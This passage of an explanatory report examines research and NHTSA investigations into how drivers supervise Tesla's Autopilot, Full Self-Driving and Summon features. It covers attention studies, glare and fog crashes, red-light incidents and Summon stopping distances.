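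Training could also have played a part. Groups A and B had heard about the system's limitations, while the researchers emphasised its benefits to group C. The software had also changed by then. After the first update, a researcher noticed that the car kept steering in places where it had previously stopped. The trial cannot separate these causes.

Drivers busy with another task also didn't always look away from the road. Group C's drivers spent a lot of time holding a phone or pressing buttons in the car, but manipulated a phone for less than 1 per cent of their time on Pilot Assist. A driver who is only holding a phone may still be watching the road.

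Drivers can relax this way even when they still have to steer. In an earlier IIHS and MIT trial, people driving a Range Rover Evoque picked up or looked at a phone more often with adaptive cruise control on, and did so even more as they got used to it. They did not text more, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

### What owners do when Autopilot comes on

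The people in the Tesla and Volvo trials borrowed their cars, but *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021) studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. As soon as they engaged Autopilot, glances downwards and at the centre of the dashboard rose above 18 per cent, and the share of hands-free driving increased by 32 per cent.

A change that happens within seconds of switching Autopilot on may not be something drivers learn over months. But these owners had used Autopilot before, and may have already learned that they could look away. A researcher would have to record the same people from their first drive to find out whether the change was learned.

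Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model of where drivers look, using glances from 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in ordinary, non-critical situations. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, they report that with Autopilot on, drivers' glances away from the road lasted longer and fewer of them were the kind that help with driving. Most of their off-road glances went down or to the centre of the dashboard and had nothing to do with driving, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than two seconds.

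The model gives good evidence that drivers look away from the road for longer when Autopilot is on, though their glances at the road last about as long as when it is off. Because it compares Autopilot on with Autopilot off, it cannot show whether owners become less attentive over time.

### Thousands of tricky situations and no late responses

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and classed 8,729 as "tricky situations", meaning ones that were challenging for the car or driver. For each of these, they judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time.

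Slashdot's *MIT Study* gives results for a slightly lower count of 8,682 cases. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 per cent of them and responded promptly in another 4.5 per cent. None responded late or missed the problem, and the remaining 4.9 per cent fell under "other". Fridman and colleagues concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", the ability to respond to difficult situations.

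The drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 per cent) on Autopilot, which is roughly nine times the Autopilot mileage in the study by Mueller and colleagues. None of them responded late in those Autopilot miles, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb for events that have not yet been observed, this does not rule out a rate of one late response in every 37,500 miles. At that rate, an owner who drives 5,000 miles a year on Autopilot would respond late once in seven or eight years, and a million such owners would still produce a large number of late responses.

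The way the researchers chose their cases is a bigger problem. They looked for tricky situations around the times when Autopilot disengaged, which often happens because an alert driver has taken over. If a driver is reading a message while the car passes dangerously close to a cyclist, but Autopilot stays on and nobody gets hurt, the incident is never counted. NHTSA's crash files have the opposite bias.

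The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* argued that the study fell well short of disproving the safety concerns about Autopilot, which seems right. But the study is evidence against the idea that Autopilot users routinely stop supervising altogether, because drivers who had done that would not have anticipated thousands of problems.

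### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as attention.

| Study | Drivers | System | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* | Autopilot users over about three years | Autopilot, up to 2019 | Responses to tricky situations around disengagements |
| Morando and colleagues | Drivers on highways | Autopilot, study published in 2021 | Length and direction of glances around disengagements |
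| Reagan and colleagues | 29 commuters, four weeks each | Volvo Pilot Assist, 2016 to 2019 | Time spent handling phones, controls, food and other objects |
| Mueller and colleagues | 14 newcomers, one month each | Autopilot, 2021 and 2022 versions | Hands, glances and other activities around alerts |

A driver who reads messages on an empty, straight road but looks up before every exit would do badly in a study of where drivers look and perfectly in a study of how they handle tricky situations, and both results would be accurate. Saving attention for places where trouble is likely works on most days, but it fails when danger appears somewhere unexpected, as it did when a truck turned across the highway at Williston.

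The choice of drivers also matters. Fridman and colleagues based their conclusions on a long period, three years according to a forum post, *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on autopilot*. People who have used Autopilot for years may know which junctions and lane markings confuse it, while newcomers still have to find out. Experience could then improve supervision in those places but weaken it elsewhere. All of the drivers had also agreed to take part in research, and people who agree to be recorded may drive more carefully than those who refuse.

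Software is another possible cause. Fridman and colleagues' drivers met a tricky situation about once every 13 miles on Autopilot, or every quarter of an hour or so, which gave them regular reasons to watch. In the cockpit experiments, people caught more failures when the computer's reliability kept changing, and a similar effect may have kept these early Autopilot users alert. Later versions may have given drivers fewer reminders. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tested it by giving the same drivers an old version and a new one.

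Even with these explanations, the reassuring result does not apply to a driver who is looking away when an unforeseeable hazard appears. But the month-long trials do not prove that attention keeps declining. Mueller and colleagues could not say whether their drivers' behaviour had settled by the fourth week. It might level off, keep getting worse, or improve after a fright.

### Three routes to poor supervision

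Cameras can record drivers taking their hands off the wheel, but not why they do it. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of the FSD Beta test version for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. They found that drivers became complacent with Autopilot over time. Some let their minds wander, attached weights to the steering wheel so they could drive hands-free, or fell asleep.

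These drivers came to over-trust the system for different reasons. Some did not know its limits. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) summarise the interviews as showing that inexperience or unclear limits led some people to use the system in unsafe places. Such drivers may watch too little because they misunderstand what the car can do, and a good explanation might correct that.

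Others knew the rules and broke them. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel knows the system requires a hand there and is deliberately defeating the check. That driver may still be over-trusting the car, because people's willingness to take a risk depends on how large they think it is. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which drivers believed that doing other activities was safer with the system on than when driving by hand. That might be true of texting, but it would still be safer not to text.

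Habit is harder to observe. Drivers interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues said their eyes, hands and feet became more relaxed as they gained experience with Autopilot. A driver can know that the car may miss a stopped truck, intend to watch for one, and still check the road a little less each week because nothing has gone wrong. Drivers of the borrowed Teslas took their hands off the wheel sooner after an alert as the weeks passed, which is some evidence of habit, although a deliberate decision would look the same on video.

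One driver can take more than one of these routes. Someone who starts out unaware of a limit may learn about it from a near miss, decide the risk is acceptable and, after six months, no longer think about it. To distinguish ignorance, accepted risk and habit, an interviewer could ask what the driver expected the car to do about a particular hazard and whether they had decided to look away.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the over-trust and misuse in these interviews to the conditions in which owners have to supervise, rather than to individual recklessness. Those conditions include a system whose decisions owners cannot understand and unclear responsibility when something goes wrong. This explanation fits the drivers who did not know the limits and, to some extent, those who slipped into a habit. It is less convincing for someone who fits a weight to the wheel, although Tesla built a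 check that a weight could satisfy.

The interviews relied on people's memories of gradual changes in themselves, and a driver whose mind wanders often doesn't notice it happening. The 103 interviews are varied, but people who agree to talk at length about their Tesla are probably keener on the technology than the average owner. The share who mentioned a habit is therefore a poor guide to how common it is.

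### What drivers say about trust and other tasks

For *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) collected questionnaire responses between November 2020 and January 2021 and kept 1,137. Of the respondents who named their car, 35 per cent drove a Tesla and 25 per cent a Toyota, so the survey covers many systems and software versions. Sixty-two per cent said they always monitored the road with the automation on, compared with 79 per cent when driving by hand. The average score for texting, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), rose from 1.64 by hand to 1.96 with automation.

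Seven respondents said they slept at the wheel at least occasionally with the automation on. Three of them said they always did, but those answers seem more likely to be jokes or mistakes than true reports.

Eighty-nine per cent of respondents trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, and 88 per cent said they monitored its performance most of the time. These answers are hard to reconcile with the videos of drivers in other studies. The questionnaire began by telling people that their eyes remain on the road and that they must supervise the car, which may have encouraged them to say that they did. The researchers also recruited at Tesla charging stations, in owners' clubs and forums, and among Toyota employees, so the sample doesn't represent drivers in general.

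In a second analysis, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) studied 628 people from the same survey who used both steering and speed assistance at least monthly in a fairly new car. People who trusted the car more also reported doing more activities unrelated to driving. Those whose trust was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher on these activities, after accounting for perceived safety and benefits.

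The link between trust and doing other things while driving is weak. Trust, perceived safety and perceived benefits together explained 9 per cent of the differences in how much people did other things. When the researchers added age, personality and the car's performance to the model, that share fell to about 1 per cent, and they reported two conflicting values for the effect of trust, one positive and one close to zero. Everyone also answered all the questions at one sitting, so the answers can't show whether drivers relaxed because they trusted the car or came to trust it after months of looking away without a crash.

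Owners who drove more each year reported slightly higher trust, which would be expected if uneventful driving builds confidence. But the mileage included driving by hand, and people who trust their cars may choose to drive further. Surveying the same owners every few months could show whether driving more raises trust or trust leads people to drive more.

The answer about drowsiness is more worrying because it has less to do with general opinions. Only 22 per cent agreed that they switched the automation off when they noticed they were getting sleepy, and 62 per cent disagreed. Some may rarely drive tired. Others may think a drowsy driver is safer with help than without it, and they could be right for the next few minutes. The danger is that they then keep driving when they would otherwise have stopped, relying on a system that needs an alert driver to supervise it.

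### From FSD Beta to FSD (Supervised)

Users described FSD Beta to Nordhoff and colleagues as unfinished technology that needed constant supervision, even though drivers had become complacent with Autopilot. This suggests that owners can adjust their checking to the system they are using, which is what Lee and See meant by functional specificity. It also fits the idea that drivers stay attentive when the car's behavior regularly requires it.

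People who supervise unreliable systems can get better at it with practice. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study of 26 safety drivers, whose job is to monitor experimental self-driving cars. These drivers learned to steer, brake or take over early, and they relied on coworkers' tips about the system's faults. Tesla owners can share tips too, but they aren't professional safety drivers.

Tesla has improved the software since those interviews, and none of the studies above recorded people using FSD (Supervised). Even in 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues relied on the interviews about Autopilot and FSD Beta to describe how Tesla's users behave. If owners supervised the Beta closely because it made frequent mistakes, they may well watch its more reliable successor less, unless something else keeps them attentive. To test this, researchers would need to record the same owners through several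 software updates and track how often the car needed help. Mueller and colleagues reported in 2024 that MIT had begun observing Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods, which could at least show how owners behave after the first month.

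## Full Self-Driving crashes in glare and fog, and with inattentive drivers

The studies of owners covered only earlier software, so most of the evidence about how people supervise FSD (Supervised) comes from crashes. NHTSA has been investigating crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In these crashes, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view was reduced or alerted the driver only just before impact.

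Drivers need some sign that the car's capability has changed to adjust their trust to match. If the road turns towards a low sun but the car holds its lane and the display looks the same, the driver will probably trust FSD as much as a minute earlier, which is now too much because glare has made it less capable. If the road happens to be empty, the car gets through the glare safely and the driver remembers another good drive.

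Drivers can see glare and fog, unlike the causes of most silent failures, but they cannot tell how much these conditions impair the cameras. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car's wipers or headlights can overcome, such as ordinary rain and darkness. A driver who has watched FSD cope with a wet night might reasonably expect it to cope with a foggy morning. Someone who can barely see the road may even prefer to let the car drive, hoping that its cameras see better.

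### How the car should detect a poor view

FSD relies entirely on cameras to find the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. Tesla used to combine cameras with radar, which does not need a clear view, but began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then developed a system to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

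When fog, dust or glare limits what the cameras pick up, FSD has to detect the problem, determine whether it can continue or should hand over control, and alert the driver. Each step takes time that the driver could otherwise use to react. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how long each step takes.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph comes over a rise into low sun, with a stationary car eight seconds (179 metres) ahead. If the software takes five seconds to recognise the glare and alert the driver, 67 metres remain. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly needs 69 metres to stop, so the car hits the stationary one at about 12 mph. If the alert came one second earlier, the driver would stop 20 metres short.

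These times are invented, and a driver who was watching and could see the stationary car would not need an alert. The alert matters most to a driver who has looked away, or who sees the obstacle but waits for their own car to avoid it, as drivers did on Volvo's test track.

Tesla also has to choose how poor visibility must be before the system responds. NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla trains software called Vision Failsafe to classify conditions, with a cut-off for when it should act. If the cut-off is too sensitive, the car will often warn the driver or brake in harmless haze, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the car will keep driving in some fog that the cameras can't see through. Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, so Tesla had a good reason to reduce them. NHTSA has asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to prevent false detections and needless braking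 in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real hazards.

In 2024 Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Tesla may have wanted to avoid alarming drivers over a minor problem, but drivers see a silent message only if they look at the screen, and a driver peering into fog has little reason to look there. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still recognised the need to intervene. NHTSA has not said how many of the crashed cars had the silent alert.

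### From four crashes to nine

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in reduced visibility struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the report and the update were connected, although NHTSA does not say so.

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian and one that reportedly injured someone. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

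| | PE24031, as opened in October 2024 | EA26002, as opened in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged problem | The car does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The car does not detect that its view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

NHTSA now includes cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years, so the larger number of vehicles doesn't show that the fault has spread. The change in the alleged problem is more significant, because the agency first asked how the car behaves in poor visibility and now also asks what information the car gives its driver.

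NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them consistently.

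Tesla analysed what its update would have done in the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, and concluded that it "may have affected" three of them. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, since an earlier alert could affect a crash even if the driver still braked too late. Tesla did not identify a likely effect in the other six.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. In July the agency asked for test results and for Tesla's view on whether the technology would have helped in each crash. Tesla's claim was only about glare, but some of the crashes involved fog or dust.

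NHTSA also wants to know more about a document Tesla submitted, titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do. The document is not public, and its title alone is not enough to conclude that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes. Radar also has limits, since the car in the Williston crash had it and still drove under a trailer.

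Tesla says drivers must stay fully attentive when using FSD, as with Autopilot, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026 and does not appear to be public. Digital Trends still treated the investigation as open in October, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a defect finding or a recall by early December.

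### What the drivers may not have known

In the July letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" both that they were responsible for stepping in and that their cars had met conditions in which FSD could not properly detect and respond to hazards.

A better alert could correct the first misunderstanding by telling the driver that the cameras can no longer see well enough. The second is harder to explain, given how often Tesla tells owners to supervise. Perhaps some drivers knew they had to watch the road but expected the car to warn them when it needed help, as a Level 3 system does. A Level 2 driver has to notice a problem even if the car does not detect it, and a car that usually gives warnings may lead drivers to assume all is well when it gives none.

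NHTSA also sent Tesla 15 examples of statements by the company and Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied that FSD is more capable than it is. In one, Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk told someone who said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight that it "can operate in all conditions". In a third, Musk was asked about texting with FSD on and answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

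A driver who believed the first two statements would have little reason to take over in fog. But NHTSA has not said that any of the nine drivers had read them, and it used the word "may" about what the drivers knew. It has asked Tesla for any research on how well owners' expectations match what FSD can do in reduced visibility.

NHTSA also hasn't said whether these drivers were looking at the road. A driver who was looking may have seen no better than the cameras did, particularly in thick dust. In that case the driver's mistake came earlier, in letting the car continue too fast for the conditions. A driver steering by hand would have felt some pressure to slow down, whereas one who is supervising has to decide that the car is going too fast and then override it.

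### The driver who said he was asleep

A message about the cameras would help a sleeping driver only if it was loud enough to wake them. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla travelling at freeway speed drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) had blocked four lanes with flares and cones while officers investigated a fatal crash, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. The emergency vehicles had their lights flashing.

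KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old man told officers he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on when his Tesla hit a patrol car. Investigators said he was not drunk. Two officers standing behind the patrol car ran out of the way. Two others sitting inside were seriously injured but left hospital the next day.

The crash resembles the emergency-scene collisions that led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot in 2021, but much about it is unconfirmed. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently established that FSD was active at impact, and that the CHP had not released the car's model or software version. The CHP also did not say whether the system had been on throughout, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on*. Nobody has established that glare from the emergency lights,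 or any other visibility problem, played a part.

A car's records can add important facts to a driver's account of a crash, as they did in Katy, Texas, four months earlier. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Her family said the driver had told officers that he had engaged Autopilot. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged FSD. But Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* reports that the car's data showed he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

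The Katy crash happened in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road, so reduced visibility does not explain it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, including why the driver pressed the pedal. The case is therefore weak evidence of over-trust, but it shows that a driver can truthfully report switching the system on and leave out that he had overridden it. At Fairfield, a sleeping driver's foot resting on the accelerator could have had a similar effect. The car's logs should show whether it did.

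If the Fairfield driver's account is accurate, FSD failed to respond to a marked closure, and the car's driver monitoring failed to stop him from sleeping through it. Investigators would still need to know how he fell asleep to judge whether he trusted the car too much. A driver who reclines the seat for a nap clearly trusts the car to drive, but one who nods off while trying to stay awake may not, since that also happens in ordinary cars.

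Automation could still contribute to the second kind of crash. A driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car will usually drift out of the lane within seconds, and a rumble strip may wake them. With FSD on, the car could carry a sleeping driver for miles. That will often prevent a crash, but the driver can then be deeply asleep when the car reaches something it cannot handle.

A crash with FSD on need not involve poor supervision. Nine days after Fairfield, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing the same interstate on foot in Vallejo at about 2:35 in the morning. The driver said FSD was on. Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports the CHP's preliminary review of the dashcam video, which shows the man stepping into the path of the car as it travelled at about 70 mph. The car braked and swerved left but still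 hit him. The CHP has not said whether the driver or the software did the braking. Either way, there may have been too little time to avoid him.

### Red lights and the time left to intervene

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, PE25012, into cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on. Insurance Journal reported that some ran red lights and others moved into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's opening document lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and no deaths. The inquiry covers about 2.88 million vehicles.

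In fog, drivers may not know what the car can detect, and even on a clear day they may see a red light without knowing what the car is about to do. NHTSA says in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it will consider whether FSD gives drivers adequate indications and warnings of its intended manoeuvres.

A car approaching a red light at 40 mph has to start braking about 53 metres before the line if it slows at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes as hard as in the earlier examples needs only 23 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 30 metres, or 1.7 seconds, of the point where the car should have started. Someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react has only 0.2 seconds to decide that the car is not going to stop. A driver with a foot already over the brake and a reaction time of 0.7 seconds has a full second.

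An attentive driver who watches the light and waits for the car to brake could therefore still run a red light. To be safe, the driver would have to brake before the car has done anything wrong, which means overruling it at many lights where it would have stopped. Most people will think that unnecessary after a few hundred successful stops.

If the car confirmed early that it had detected the red light and was going to stop, the driver would have more time to respond when the confirmation didn't appear. This would work only if the confirmation was reliable and the driver could take it in without looking away from the junction for long.

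Forty-four of the 58 incidents came from complaints to NHTSA, and only three of those complaints involved crashes. Many of the people who complained had therefore seen the car make a mistake without crashing. NHTSA's count is more useful than a list of crashes alone because it includes these mistakes, although it can't show how often drivers intervened without reporting it.

### Whether fewer errors bring weaker supervision

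The laboratory experiments and the interviews with owners both give reasons to expect that people will watch FSD less as it improves. Whether that makes driving more dangerous depends on how much less. The number of crashes depends on how often the car makes a dangerous error and how often the driver fails to correct it. Some invented figures show how the two can trade off:

| Software and supervision | Dangerous errors | Errors the driver fails to correct | Resulting crashes |
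|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, close supervision | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Newer version, weaker supervision | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| Newer version, much weaker supervision | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 1 per 50,000 miles |

In the second row, drivers are five times as likely to miss an error, but crashes have halved because the software makes a tenth as many errors. In the third row, drivers are 20 times as likely to miss an error, so the better software has doubled the number of crashes. The number of crashes stays the same when supervision gets worse by the same factor as the software gets better.

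None of the FSD investigations provides enough information to fill in such a table, and the distance driven is missing, as it is for the Autopilot crashes. By the time the count rose from four crashes to nine, NHTSA had had more time to find cases, Tesla's answers had revealed some the agency had not known about, and many more people were using FSD, so the rise is not evidence that supervision got worse.

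The Fairfield case fits the claim better than any of the nine, because a driver who falls asleep at freeway speed has stopped supervising the car. But one driver's unconfirmed account cannot show that he would have stayed awake with worse software, or that other drivers are also falling asleep.

The glare and fog cases point to another danger. When FSD improves in easy conditions, even drivers who stay just as careful can get less warning about the difficult ones. Suppose an early version makes ten dangerous errors in a given distance, eight in clear weather and two in fog. A later version makes one in clear weather and still makes two in fog. Its owners will rightly trust it more on a clear day. But two thirds of its errors now happen in fog, up from a fifth, and an owner who rarely drives in fog will hardly ever see them.

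NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven in each mode in every month since July 2024, and for the software version in every relevant crash. With this data, NHTSA could tell whether crashes per mile have risen or fallen as FSD changed, but not how closely drivers were watching.

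## Summon and automated parking

In all the crashes described so far, the driver was sitting in the car and could reach the brake. A Summon user has only the button on the phone. The car moves slowly, so its mistakes usually damage property rather than people. NHTSA investigated Summon collisions from January 2025 to April 2026. In some of them, even a user who was watching closely may not have had time to stop the car.

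### A Summon session, step by step

An owner first enables Summon in the car's settings and accepts a pop-up notice. Tesla's *Summon*, a section of the Model S manual, lists the conditions for each session. The car must be in Park on private property, with its doors closed, its cameras calibrated and at least 34 psi in every tyre. The user must be within 85 metres and have a clear line of sight. A session of Actually Smart Summon then goes like this:

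1. The user opens the Tesla app and presses Summon. The app displays a map and live pictures from some of the car's cameras.
2. The user chooses "Come to Me", which sends the car to the phone's GPS position, or "Go to Target", which sends it to a pin on the map.
3. The user presses and holds the button. The car turns on its headlights, shifts into gear and moves off slowly, steering round obstacles.
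4. To stop the car, the user releases the button. Pressing it again resumes the session.
5. When the car arrives, it flashes its hazard lights and shifts into Park.

Tesla warns that "a slight delay occurs" between when the user releases the button and when the car stops, and that the delay depends on the phone's connection to the car. Tesla doesn't say how long the delay lasts. In its instructions for Dumb Summon, it tells owners that the car stops immediately when they release the button, but its general warning about the delay covers that mode too.

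The car also stops if the phone goes to sleep or loses its connection, if somebody opens a door, or once it has travelled 475 metres or the session has lasted seven and a half minutes. The car slows to 3 mph when it is more than 85 metres from the phone, pauses beyond 100 metres, and ends the session beyond 105. A user can therefore be supervising a moving car from almost 100 metres away.

Requiring the user to hold down a button is a sensible precaution, because the car stops if the user drops the phone or the signal is lost. But the button detects only a thumb on the screen, and someone can hold it down while talking to a friend.

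Tesla is less consistent about line of sight. In a later Model Y edition of *Summon*, Tesla tells owners to make sure they have a clear view of the car before they start, but twice describes keeping that view as "recommended". The phone's connection helps the car enforce a maximum distance, but the car can't use it to detect whether a van is blocking the owner's view.

Users also have to decide whether to watch the car or the app. In a Model Y edition of *Smart Summon*, which covers the previous version of the feature, Tesla told users there was "no need to look at the mobile app" and that they should keep their eyes on the car. The app now shows camera pictures "for better supervision". From across a car park, a user can see where the car is heading but perhaps not the post behind its bumper. The pictures may show the post, but a user who is studying them isn't watching the rest of the car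 park.

People tend to want Summon when supervising the car is inconvenient. InsideEVs describes a video of a woman outside a shop in the rain, with a shopping bag in one hand and her phone in the other. Her Model Y stopped for pedestrians who walked in front of it, then turned on its hazard lights before it reached her, and she walked out into the rain to get in.

### From ultrasonic sensors to cameras

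Tesla's original Summon moved a car up to 39 feet (12 metres) into or out of a parking space, according to J.D. Power's *What is Tesla Smart Summon?*. In September 2019, Tesla added Smart Summon, which could steer round corners. It released Actually Smart Summon in the United States in September 2024.

| | Smart Summon | Actually Smart Summon |
|---|---|---|
| How the car senses obstacles | Ultrasonic sensors and cameras | Cameras |
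| Maximum distance from the phone | 65 metres | 85 metres at normal speed |
| Maximum travel in one session | 145 metres | 475 metres |
| What the app displays | Map | Map and live camera pictures |

An ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to a nearby object directly, by timing the echo of a sound pulse. A camera system has to work out the distance from images, and it can't do so for anything outside the cameras' view. Tesla warns that Summon cannot detect obstacles in the blind spots near the front wings, very narrow obstacles, or things hanging from a ceiling, such as bicycles.

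The software also changed, from hand-written rules in Smart Summon to the neural networks of FSD version 12 in Actually Smart Summon, according to Not a Tesla App, a site that follows Tesla's updates. The site also says Smart Summon was available on cars with ultrasonic sensors. IoT World Today's *Tesla Rolls out Improved Self-Driving Parking Tech* attributes the gap between the two versions to Tesla's removal of radar. But in an older Model 3 edition of *Smart Summon*, Tesla said the feature depended on ultrasonic sensors, cameras, GPS and the phone signal, and did not mention radar.

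Smart Summon also hit things, so the missing ultrasonic sensors may not fully explain later collisions with posts. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it had 12 complaints about similar crashes with Smart Summon and one about its replacement. Those counts don't show which is safer, because Smart Summon had been on sale for about five years and its replacement for about four months. In one widely reported accident, a Model Y using Smart Summon hit a jet at an airport in Spokane, Washington. Tesla had warned owners that the car might not stop for very high objects, such as a shelf, and much of an aircraft is well above a car's bumper.

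An owner who has used Smart Summon on the same driveway for years may not realise how much has changed in a new Tesla. The button in the app works the same way, but the sensors and software are different, so past experience is little help in predicting how the new car will behave. In an early test, InsideEVs found that Actually Smart Summon worked well over much longer distances than its predecessor, but it once got stuck for a few minutes while backing out of a space.

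### What NHTSA found

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24033, on 6 January 2025, after one complaint and three media reports of cars that had failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. Hetzner (2025) wrote in *Tesla feature that allows drivers to summon parked cars using their phones* that the investigation covered an estimated 2,585,000 cars, including every Tesla model with FSD except the Cybertruck, on which Tesla had not yet enabled the summon feature. NHTSA said in its *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the case, that in several alleged crashes "the user had too little reaction time" to prevent the collision, either by watching the car or by releasing the button.

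NHTSA also noted that Tesla had not reported any Summon crashes under a standing order that covers driver-assistance systems. Hetzner called this an alleged compliance failure, but the order applies to crashes on publicly accessible roads, and Tesla intends Summon for private property. The lack of reports therefore does not by itself show that Tesla violated the order.

By the time NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. Tesla reported 142 of the incidents. Nobody was hurt, no airbag went off and no vehicle needed towing. According to NHTSA's closing *ODI Resume* (2026), the cars most often hit parking gates, vehicles in neighbouring spaces and short bollards. This typically happened early in a session, for example while the car was reversing close to an obstacle or a kerb. The app did not give users a complete view around the car, which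 made it harder to see an impact coming.

NHTSA wrote that "a fraction of 1%" of millions of Summon sessions resulted in an incident. *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed*, a news report on the CarComplaints website, misreported this as "only 1%", which is far too high. In just two million sessions, 1 per cent would be 20,000 incidents. NHTSA counted 159, which would be about 0.008 per cent, or one in 12,600 sessions.

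The true rate is probably higher, because an owner who scrapes a bollard may pay for the repair without reporting it. NHTSA's count rose from 16 when it opened its investigation, including the 12 complaints about the older feature, to 159, largely because it asked Tesla for records. The average over all sessions also combines cars leaving empty driveways with cars backing out between two parked cars, so the risk in a crowded car park could be many times the average.

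NHTSA said it closed the case because incidents were infrequent and low in severity. It added that the closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", and that it could act again if circumstances warranted. A driver who read only that the investigation had ended might wrongly conclude that NHTSA had approved the feature.

### How far the car goes before a user can stop it

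Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has published a typical stopping distance for Summon, but assumed figures give a rough estimate. Suppose the car is reversing at 1 metre per second, a slow walk, and it takes 1.3 seconds for the user to react and release the button and for the signal to reach the car. If the car then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it travels about 1.5 metres in total before stopping.

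The car covers 1.3 metres during the delay. It then takes about 0.17 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 1 ÷ 6), so it travels about 1.5 metres after the user sees that something is wrong. If a bollard is 1 metre behind the bumper at that point, the car hits it before the brakes come on.

| Speed | Delay before braking | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
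| 1 m/s | 0.8 seconds | 1.0 metres |
| 1 m/s | 1.3 seconds | 1.5 metres |
| 1 m/s | 2 seconds | 2.2 metres |
| 2 m/s | 1.3 seconds | 3.3 metres |

Nearly all of the stopping distance comes from the delay before the car brakes. In the main example, braking twice as hard would save only 8 centimetres, while halving the speed would save about 80. A faster connection would shorten the delay but would not remove the user's reaction time.

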